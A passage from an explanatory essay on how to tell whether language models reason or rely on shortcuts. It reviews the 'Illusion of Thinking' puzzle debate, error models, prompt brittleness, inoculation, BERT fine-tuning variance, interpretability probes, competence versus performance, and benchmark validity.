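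People's answers can show whether the items are clear, as they did for HANS, and whether one set is harder than another. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) noticed in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models did worse on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, than on the 2024 ones. People had done better on the 2025 problems, so those problems were probably not harder. The models may have seen the 2024 problems in training. The comparison is rough because different people enter the competition each year.

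### The Illusion of Thinking

Because of such doubts, Shojaee and colleagues, who work at Apple, turned to four puzzles whose size they could control:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
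- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and o3-mini, another reasoning model. Each made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A simulator checked every move.

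The models without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to almost zero on large ones. As the reasoning models approached this point, they started to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Supplying the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models fail to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

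### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues had used a three-person boat with six or more pairs, and no sequence of crossings can get them all across. The simulator counted every answer to these puzzles as a failure, even if the model correctly said that there was no solution.

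A solver would have caught this. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, which gives 2¹³, or 8,192, arrangements. A computer can search them all in well under a second.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They replied that most models had already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 crossings. That is a fair answer for the models they tested, and it shows that the impossible puzzles hadn't caused the whole effect.

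*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. A puzzle is solvable if the boat holds at least four people, or if the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1, where k is the boat's capacity. Gemini had little trouble with a two-person boat, and it reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. It did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, the largest solvable case for that boat.

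The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because the 197-crossing solution repeats one simple pattern. With a boat for four, two pairs cross and one pair rows back until everyone is across, and no actor ever leaves their agent. The result does show that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty, which Lawsen had also argued.

### Answers that are too long

Lawsen's other main objection was that models may have stopped because the answers were too long. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi takes about 41,000 tokens, and a 13-disk one takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models almost always succeeded, though Lawsen admits running too few trials to draw firm conclusions.

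The limit can't explain most of the failures. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before reaching nine disks, when a full answer would have fitted easily. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They add that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. They also object that the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi is probably in the models' training data, so a model may only need to recall it.

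Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation by asking Gemini for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle with only four disks. The copies usually made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution, which looks more like a failure to plan than a lack of output space.

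### Small mistakes over many moves

There is a third explanation, in which the model knows what to do but occasionally slips. If it gets each move right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of a perfect solution is:

P(success) = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

| Disks | Moves | One slip per 100 moves | One slip per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
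| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% |

A model that gets 99% of moves right at every puzzle size would therefore seem to collapse between five and eight disks. Its first mistake would come at around move 100 on average, however long the puzzle was. The early mistakes that Shojaee and colleagues cite against the length explanation are what we would expect from occasional slips.

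They did try to rule out a related explanation, that random sampling caused the errors, by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable next word. It still failed, and slightly earlier. But the most probable word can still be wrong, so this test rules out only slips caused by random sampling.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found similar collapses on nine puzzles with newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They hypothesized that a model's accuracy should fall gradually if it really reasons and abruptly if it matches patterns. But their paper also gives the formula above, which produces an abrupt fall from a constant rate of slips, so the shape of the curve can't distinguish reasoning from pattern matching.

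In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested the slip explanation directly. They asked models for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle and labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. The prompt gave a simple rule for which disk to move at each step. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with reasoning on, still failed as c grew.

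The formula with independent slips didn't fit their results well, so they derived another. It assumes that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, add up until the model picks a wrong token. It has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²))

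If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. The general formula fitted most of the results on eight repetitive tasks. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, but it did once the prompt prescribed a method, which suggests that the model had been switching methods.

A good fit from a curve with two adjustable numbers doesn't prove that the mechanism is right. But Shojaee and colleagues agree with Raju and Netrapalli that models fail even when they are told the method. The two groups disagree about whether carrying out a known method without mistakes is part of reasoning. If it is, these models reason unreliably over long stretches; otherwise, the long Tower of Hanoi puzzles mainly measure something other than reasoning.

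The puzzles also weren't built to separate a particular shortcut from the right method, so failure on the large ones is weak evidence of shortcut use. More detailed scoring would help. *LEAD* (2026) has models write the resulting position after every move, which shows whether a model chose a wrong move or lost track of the disks. The limits on what models can solve have shifted since 2025. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro does well on Blocks World with reasoning, even when the puzzle is disguised.

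### Changing the prompt

Once the test seems sound, the next thing to check is the prompt. For instance, requiring a one-word answer may explain much of the models' poor performance on the causal questions in CounterBench. If the failure disappears when the prompt is reworded or lets the model write out its reasoning, the model could already do the task.

Brittlebench shows how much a model's performance can depend on wording. Besides the word-level changes used earlier as controls, Romanou and colleagues padded prompts with characters such as quotation marks, added irrelevant material such as a persona, and paraphrased the questions. Another model judged that 99.8% of a sample of the altered items still contained everything needed for the answer.

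These changes affected some models more than others. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by at most 0.4 points on average, but it lowered the score of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning by 5.7. The most harmful kind of padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by almost 22 points. Among six open models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases, so a claim that one model has a larger gap than another needs evidence from more than one prompt.

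Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. For each item, they looked at the share of wordings that the model got right, here called s:

total variance = variance of s between items + average of s × (1 − s)

The last term is the part due to wording. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 items right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets each of the other 20 right with half of its wordings. Its average accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Wording contributes 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 24% of the total.

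The real share was about half for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These are upper limits, because each model answered each version once and some answers might have changed even without rewording. The share can also be high for a model that rarely fails. If it gets 98% of items right and its few errors all depend on the wording, most of its small variance will come from wording.

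Written reasoning corrected 2.4 times as many of Claude Opus 4.5's answers as it spoiled, but it only slightly reduced the harm from typos, missing common words and extra spaces. These changes lowered accuracy by 2.4 points with written reasoning and 2.8 points when Claude answered directly. For a targeted gap, the researcher should compare prompts with and without written reasoning and try several wordings of each. If the gap remains in all of them, it probably doesn't come from the prompt.

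### Training on a few diagnostic items

A model may also fail because its training data contained too few items of the relevant kind. Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed a test for this called inoculation. The researcher takes a model already trained on the ordinary data, trains it further on a small number of diagnostic items, and then tests it on new items of both kinds. They describe three outcomes:

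- The gap closes and ordinary accuracy holds. The original training data probably lacked variety, and the model could learn the missing part easily.
- Both scores stay about the same. The model itself probably has a weakness, since it didn't adapt even after seeing examples.
- Ordinary accuracy falls. The two datasets pull the model in different directions, perhaps because they have different label frequencies or different cues.

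They tried this on two older neural networks trained on MNLI, ESIM and DA, which output only a label. One diagnostic set added "and true is true" to every hypothesis, and another added "and false is not true". After training on just 100 items from either set, ESIM recovered over 90% of its lost accuracy and still did well on MNLI. A set with spelling mistakes gave the second outcome, even for a version of ESIM that took individual letters as input.

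The numerical set produced the third outcome. After training on 100 examples, ESIM closed the whole gap but got substantially worse at MNLI. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Three rules were enough to score over 80%, so it more likely learned something like those rules.

The same doubt applies to the first outcome, a closed gap. All the items in a set ended with the same phrase, so the model could have learned to ignore that phrase without getting better at handling word overlap or negation. Retraining BERT on HANS-like items similarly replaced some shortcuts with others. A closed gap shows that the model can learn to do well on these items, but the researcher needs new items of a different form to find out how it does so.

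The second outcome is ambiguous too, because more examples or different training settings might have worked. If nearly all the diagnostic items have one label, inoculation will mostly teach the model to give that label. Liu and colleagues accept that their method reveals little in such cases.

Other models have shown the third outcome. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes training a RoBERTa model for INFOTABS, a table-based NLI dataset, on 100 to 300 altered items. The model got better at the altered items and worse at the original test sets. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) describes training models on diagnostic items to make them rely less on cues. After such training, a researcher needs a different test to find out whether the model still relies on those cues.

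### Inoculation on 36 kinds of inference

In *CURRICULUM*, Chen and Gao (2022) combined inoculation with two further checks. They collected 36 datasets, each for a different kind of inference, such as counting, spatial reasoning or understanding puns, and converted them to NLI. They then inoculated a RoBERTa model with 10 to 1,000 examples per label. The model had already been trained on several large NLI datasets and output only labels.

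The model reached high accuracy on about 64% of the datasets and didn't improve significantly on 25%. The usual interpretation is that the first group reveals gaps in the training data and the second reveals weaknesses in the model.

The first extra check was to test a model that saw only the hypotheses. It also did well on a third of the 36 datasets, so the full model's success there may come from cues in the hypotheses. The full model did well and the hypothesis-only model did badly on only 31% of the datasets.

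For the second check, Chen and Gao split each dataset into an easy and a hard half, trained the model on one half and tested it on the other. They measured an item's difficulty by how much seeing it raises a model's probability for the right label:

information = log₂ p(label, given the item) − log₂ p(label, given nothing)

If a model gives the right label a probability of 0.5 without seeing the item and 0.9 after seeing it, the item provides 0.85 bits of information. If the probability instead falls to 0.1, the value is −2.3 bits, so the item is hard.

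The model did well in both directions on only 22% of the datasets, and on 58% it failed to generalise. On questions about how things are related, for instance, it scored 83% when trained and tested on easy items and 98% when trained and tested on hard ones. When trained on easy items and tested on hard ones, it scored 38%. Ordinary inoculation on the same dataset had given 91%, which would have suggested that the model only lacked practice.

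Dividing the items into an easy half and a hard half makes the check severe. Hard items are those that mislead a model, so the hard half probably contains many items whose cues point to the wrong label. A model trained on one half may then learn a cue that leads it to wrong answers on the other. This split is useful for detecting cues, but it doesn't show how the model would do on a more natural mixture of items.

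### Repeating the training

Two copies of a model can learn different rules from the same data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The copies started from the same pre-trained parameters and differed only in the order of the training items and the random starting values of the layer that outputs the label.

The 100 copies behaved almost identically on MNLI. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label to 93% of the items on average. Of the 9,815 items, every copy got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. Some of those 526 seem to be mislabelled. Others are puzzling, such as "Clearly, yes", which entails "Obviously, the answer is yes".

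On the HANS items where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer, the copies scored between 5% and 55%. On those where the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object, scores ranged from 0% to 66%, so BERT's earlier score of 0% on the swaps was at the bottom of a wide range. On the overlap items as a whole, even the best copy scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so none of them handled these sentences reliably. The results for the other two rules varied much less.

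The likely reason is that MNLI contains very few items on which the overlap rule fails. A copy that follows the rule and a copy that makes some use of grammar do equally well on the training data, so training produces one or the other by chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the more and less successful copies also lie in separate basins, which are regions of parameter settings that fit the training data well, with worse settings between them.

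A gap in one trained copy may thus be weak evidence about the architecture or the dataset. If a new training method raises a HANS score by 20 points in a single run, another run of the old method might score just as high. A failure that appears in every run is much better evidence. Few people can afford to train a large commercial model twice, and querying the same copy again doesn't replace comparing runs, since all its answers come from one training run.

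### Looking inside the model

The last check is to look for the point inside the model where a failure begins, as Qu and Gomes did when they traced the effect of a tempting clause to the planning stage. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, tried this with harmless rewording. They made 677 pairs from GSM8K problems by changing a character's name or rewriting a number, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". They then had three non-reasoning models solve each problem and mark their final answer.

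| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the change, wrong after | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| After a name change | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| After a number change | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Failures fixed by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

These rates are surprisingly high. They count only answers that went from right to wrong, and others may have gone from wrong to right, so accuracy may have fallen by less. But Mirzadeh and colleagues found no drop in accuracy for Llama 3 8B with new names and numbers. For 23.5% of answers to go wrong without a net loss, the model would have to solve nearly every problem it had failed before. The two studies therefore seem to disagree, perhaps because Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved problems in their prompt.

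Han and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layer where a model's predictions for the two versions of a problem diverge. The lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show what word the model would choose if it stopped there. In all three models, the predictions diverged earlier in pairs where the answer went wrong. In Mistral, the average was layer 9.1 for these pairs and 11.6 for the others.

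The difference is too small to predict individual failures well. The best predictor was the share of later layers in which the two versions drifted further apart. Given one pair that failed and one that didn't, it would pick out the failure at most 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Han and colleagues then took 60 failures per model and patched in activations from the original problem, one layer at a time. This fixed most of Llama's failures and almost none of Mistral's or Qwen's. They call Llama's failures localised, Mistral's distributed and Qwen's entangled. Yet switching off a single component fixed 29 of Qwen's 60 failures. A failure counted as fixed if this worked at any of Qwen's 28 layers, so with that many attempts some fixes may be luck.

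If these categories describe real causes, they should predict which failures are easy to repair. Adding a correction to the activations repaired 12.2% of Llama's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. This order matches the prediction, but with only one model in each category, it could easily be a coincidence. Even in Llama, where patching had fixed 72% of the sampled failures, the best general repair left almost nine in ten failures unfixed.

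## What a gap shows about understanding, and what its absence shows

Once a researcher has ruled out a faulty test, a misleading prompt and an unlucky training run, it is tempting to conclude that the model doesn't reason. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The model does worse on the diagnostic items than on matched ordinary items.
2. Both sets need the same reasoning, and nothing else makes the diagnostic items harder for the model.
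3. A model that reasoned on this task would do equally well on both sets.
4. Therefore, the model does not reason on this task.

Paired tests can usually settle premise 1. Testing premise 2 requires a separate control for each kind of edit. Premise 3 is a claim about what to expect of a reasoner, not an experimental result. Even if all three hold, the conclusion applies only to the task tested. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore need further premises to get from results on arithmetic word problems to their hypothesis that current models cannot reason logically.

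*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses a more cautious version, which it calls the robustness strategy. Its example is a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on other teachers' tests. The tutor should then doubt that the student understands arithmetic, because cheating or memorised answers would explain the results better. In this version, a failure lowers our confidence that the ability is there but doesn't prove that it is missing. The size of the drop should depend on how well other explanations fit.

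### Would a reasoner ever fail?

The argument is strongest for BERT on SimpleLogic, the small logic problems about Alice. Zhang and colleagues point out that the correct procedure is the same no matter how the problems are sampled. A model that had learned it would therefore succeed on every sample. BERT failed on some, so it had not learned the procedure. The usual alternative explanations, such as confusing wording or a network that is too small, don't apply here.

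Strictly, though, this proves only that BERT does not carry out the correct procedure perfectly, and people don't either. Someone who can add three-digit numbers knows how to add thirty-digit ones but will probably make mistakes, and those mistakes wouldn't mean that the person can't add.

A more careful version of premise 3 allows occasional slips, as long as they don't depend on irrelevant features of the problem. People don't meet this standard either. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with language models' mistakes on an old riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured boy, "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models have given the same answer even when the riddle was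 changed so that the mother died in the crash. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a learned answer too quickly.

The comparison is limited, since people did much better than most models on the altered riddles that Fascendini and colleagues wrote. Occasional slips also can't explain BERT's results on some of the logic problems, where it did little better than guessing.

Critics can also apply a double standard. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term *anthropofabulation* for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives an example, in which critics expect near-perfect grammar from a model but ignore people's mistakes. A fair comparison would test both under matched conditions and either excuse such mistakes in both or count them in both.

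The verdict also depends on how finely we define the ability. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. Take the model that subtracted five small kiwis from Oliver's total. If arithmetic reasoning includes deciding which facts matter, the model reasoned badly. If it means only carrying out a suitable calculation once the relevant facts have been identified, the model's answer is little evidence of how well it reasons.

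### Competence and performance

A model may also have an ability that a test doesn't reveal. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. English speakers who know the grammar still get lost in sentences with many nested clauses because their memory is limited.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines, using two cases from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show when an unsupported object floats. This suggests that they do know and merely have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. To remove that obstacle, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee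 called Nim, who learned some words but never mastered the grammar. This confirmed a real difference in ability that the vocal tract didn't explain.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: giving machines human limitations, giving people the machines' limitations, and adapting the task to each. For example, some image-recognition networks label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These errors are less strange than they seem, because the networks must choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from the same labels, they agreed with the networks more often than expected by chance.

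A fair comparison can also confirm a failure. Nine image networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Firestone could find no superficial obstacle that would explain the failure and concluded that the difference between people and networks was real, at least for networks of that design.

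Language models have benefited from similar corrections. In one study, people beat early models at matching verbs to subjects in nested clauses, but the people had received instructions and practice, while the models saw only the sentences. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that when Andrew Lampinen put two example sentences in the prompt, a 7-billion-parameter model that did not write out reasoning did at least as well as people.

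Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. This definition does not mention knowledge. They describe three things that can hide competence. The task may make an irrelevant demand, such as asking a model to say which of two sentences is better English when we could compare the probabilities it gives them. The model may have too little computation available, as when it must answer without writing out its steps. Or another process inside the model may interfere.

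It can be hard to tell which of a test's demands are irrelevant to the ability being tested. Models that could complete analogies such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without tools. The drop in accuracy fits both explanations. Retesting the models with a reliable way to count would help decide between the two explanations.

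The distinction is useful only when a researcher can name the obstacle, remove it and see whether the model then succeeds. Otherwise, defenders could excuse any failure by blaming an unknown obstacle.

Some researchers doubt that the distinction applies to language models. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that more time or working memory would help a person with nested clauses, but that there is no reason to expect the same of a model. That is plausible for models that answer immediately, but less so for reasoning models. In CenterBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed much better on deeply nested sentences when it could reason first, although that test measures comprehension, not judgements of grammar.

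Others accept the distinction but draw it differently. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to text, and its performance in how it responds to prompts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model (one that has only been pre-trained) that can't answer a question about a character's false belief in the required format, but still gives the right completion a higher probability. That competence matters to a scientist studying what the model has learned, but someone deciding whether to rely on the model may care more about its performance, since an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out is of little use.

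### Reasoning and shortcuts in the same model

A model can both reason and use shortcuts, whereas the argument from failure rests on the assumption that it does only one. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. One network had already formed a general method for these sums, but answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with its results on new ones. Other networks used several methods at once.

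*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) argues that language models can fall anywhere between the two, depending on how much of a certain mathematical structure their training data contains. A model may proceed step by step when the next step is clear and fall back on statistical patterns when it is ambiguous.

Shortcut use and reasoning can both contribute to one answer. A model misled by an irrelevant clause in a word problem may choose the wrong operation and then calculate correctly. Balepur and colleagues found that models shown only the answer choices often combine crude cues with sensible guesses about the missing question.

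It is therefore often more useful to ask how many answers a shortcut decides. Suppose a shortcut is always right on one set of items and always wrong on a matched set. It decides a share *s* of the model's answers, and on the rest the model reasons with accuracy *a*:

accuracy where the shortcut is right = s + (1 − s) × a

accuracy where the shortcut is wrong = (1 − s) × a

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *s*, so the gap estimates the share of answers that come from the shortcut. On the HANS subsequence items, GPT-4 answering directly scored 96% where the rule holds and 74% where it fails, so about 22% of its answers came from the shortcut. For Llama 2 13B, which scored 100% and 6%, the share was 94%. Saying that both models "fail to reason" would hide this large difference. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the two sets are equally hard to reason about and counts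 any general preference for "entailment" as part of the shortcut.

People may also combine the two. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 46 language models with two groups of people on common-sense questions about everyday situations and found similar patterns of answers. Inside the models, they found both abstract representations and ones tied to the content of a question, but the content-specific ones made the models' answers resemble people's. They suggest that everyday causal reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models.

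This weakens the assumption that human reasoning can't be pattern matching. But Studdiford and Lupyan examined the internal workings of only the models, not of people, and similar answers can come from different processes. Their questions were about everyday causes, so the result may not apply to formal logic or mathematics.

### When there is no gap

A model that does equally well on ordinary and diagnostic items may be reasoning, but it may instead have trained on similar items or be using a subtler shortcut that the test doesn't target. After training on HANS-like items, for example, BERT mastered some HANS templates by learning to reject whole types of clause.

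*Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of Maha, who finds her way around a city. As long as she keeps arriving, we can't tell whether she is using a map or just following a rule about turning right. If a street on her route is blocked, the rule will fail, but a map will let her find another way. A diagnostic set is like one blocked street, so a model that passes it has avoided one particular shortcut. Success on many unrelated sets is much better evidence that the model has something like a map.

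In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden shortcuts in models that matched people's accuracy. They used 480 ConceptARC puzzles. Each shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers also asked for the rule in words and judged whether it captured the idea the puzzle's designers intended.

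The table shows results for three reasoning models that received the grids as numbers and could run Python programs. People saw the grids as pictures.

| | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

In one puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colours, sort them by their code numbers and return the second smallest. The rule gave the right answer, but it would probably stop working if someone renumbered the colours.

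The comparison with people is imperfect because about 19% of the rules people wrote for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify, and people who saw numbers instead of pictures might also have used the numbers. A model may not have used the rule it wrote to solve the puzzle, although the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues checked. When they ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule stayed in the same category in all three runs only 54–56% of the time. A model may therefore use the intended idea in one attempt and a shortcut in the next.

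When the models saw pictures, accuracy instead understated how often they understood the rule. With Python, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often understood the rule but couldn't apply it, partly because they misjudged the size of the grid.

An unfamiliar method isn't necessarily a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf warn against *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it doesn't solve problems the way people do. A model that adds by a method no person uses can still add, provided the method works in general. Sorting colours by arbitrary code numbers doesn't work in general.

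More test cases per rule make a lucky success less likely. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each for *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026). The best of the reasoning models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

Occasional slips could produce the same numbers as unreliable rules, so these numbers are weaker evidence of unreliable rules than they seem. Suppose a model finds the right rule for 70% of the puzzles and then gets 90% of their grids right, with independent errors. It would score 63% on the grids (0.7 × 0.9) and solve all ten grids in 24% of the puzzles (0.7 × 0.9¹⁰). Other combinations would fit too, including unreliable rules for many puzzles, so we can't tell from the two totals which explanation is right.

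Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, had similar representations even when their rules and layouts were quite different. This suggests that the models had learned some general concepts. However, Millière and Rathkopf note that information found in a network sometimes contributes little to its answers. To show that a model uses these concepts, researchers would have to alter the representations and see whether the answers change.

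### How far a result should change our minds

Bayes' rule shows why controls matter so much. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a model mainly uses a shortcut and that it mainly reasons. We expect a gap 90% of the time from a shortcut user and 30% of the time from a reasoner, because the edits might have made the items harder or less clear. If we then find a gap:

P(shortcut | gap) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

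If good controls reduce a reasoner's chance of showing a gap from 30% to 5%, the same gap raises the probability that the model is using a shortcut to about 95%. The table also shows what to conclude if there is no gap.

| Result | Chance if the model uses a shortcut | Chance if it reasons | Probability of a shortcut afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, weak controls | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Gap, good controls | 90% | 5% | 95% |
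| No gap, good controls | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| No gap, but the model may have trained on similar items | 60% | 95% | 39% |

In the last row, a model that uses a shortcut has a good chance of passing because it has trained on similar items, so finding no gap barely changes our initial estimate of 50%.

The conclusion also depends on how likely we thought a shortcut was before the test. If we had put the chance at only 10%, a gap with weak controls would raise it to 25%, and one with good controls to 67%. A second gap adds as much evidence as the first only if the two tests don't share a flaw. If both use the same ambiguous wording, the second result adds little evidence.

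All these numbers are invented, and researchers will disagree about the real ones, but writing down their estimates at least shows where they disagree. Someone who thinks models often fail edited items even when they reason should treat a gap of any size as weak evidence until better controls are available.

### Whether a test measures what it names

A test can reveal a real difference and still have a misleading name. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed to test things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality.

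In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested concepts. Only 53% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

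Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as a worked example. They consider it generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning. Its creators said the problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in either skill or from an arithmetic mistake. To separate these causes, Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill a problem needs, and letting models answer with a mathematical expression that a computer evaluates.

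Psychologists check whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing (*convergent validity*) and differs from measures of other things (*discriminant validity*). Accuracy gaps need the same checks. If a gap on HANS reflects reliance on word overlap, models with large gaps should also do poorly on other tests for that reliance. If the gap is instead larger in models that are more sensitive to typing errors, it probably reflects general fragility.

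Results on HANS support the claim that BERT often treated word overlap as sufficient for entailment, but not the broader claim that BERT understood nothing about language. The narrower claim is also more useful to a developer because it identifies what to fix.

### The case for and against reasoning

Lappin argues that language models do more than repeat their training data, but that they do well on familiar kinds of problem and worse on unfamiliar ones, which suggests sophisticated pattern recognition instead of general reasoning. In one study he reviews, researchers reworded textbook optimisation problems, such as choosing what to pack in a bag with a weight limit. The models' accuracy fell quickly as the number of items grew, and a simple program that always made the best immediate choice did as well as most of the models.

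Much of this evidence is old. That study used versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which wrote out steps but were not reasoning models, and it had no human participants. Another of Lappin's examples supports the opposite view, since RoBERTa's score on inferences from computer science papers fell by only about two points when the model was tested on a different branch of the subject.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) compares a language model to a student who has seen many worked solutions and can solve new problems in the same format. Such a student might outscore other people without understanding the subject. Fascendini and colleagues cite another sign of shallow learning: models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A.

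The student analogy explains both high scores and odd failures, but it also predicts trouble when the format changes. GPT-5, which reasons before answering, solved every problem in a set of deep logic problems even when random strings replaced the adjectives. A sceptic can reply that the format was still familiar, and outsiders can't check what GPT-5 trained on. But the sceptic then needs to say how unfamiliar a problem must be for a correct answer to count as evidence of understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues add that any such threshold should consider how much people also depend on practice and familiar wording.

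Grzankowski and colleagues also answer the common objection that models only predict the next word. Predicting what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a logic problem. The training objective doesn't determine which method a model learns, just as a description of someone's neurons doesn't rule out that the person is reasoning. This is a good reply to the claim that such models can't reason, but we still need tests to find out whether a particular model does.

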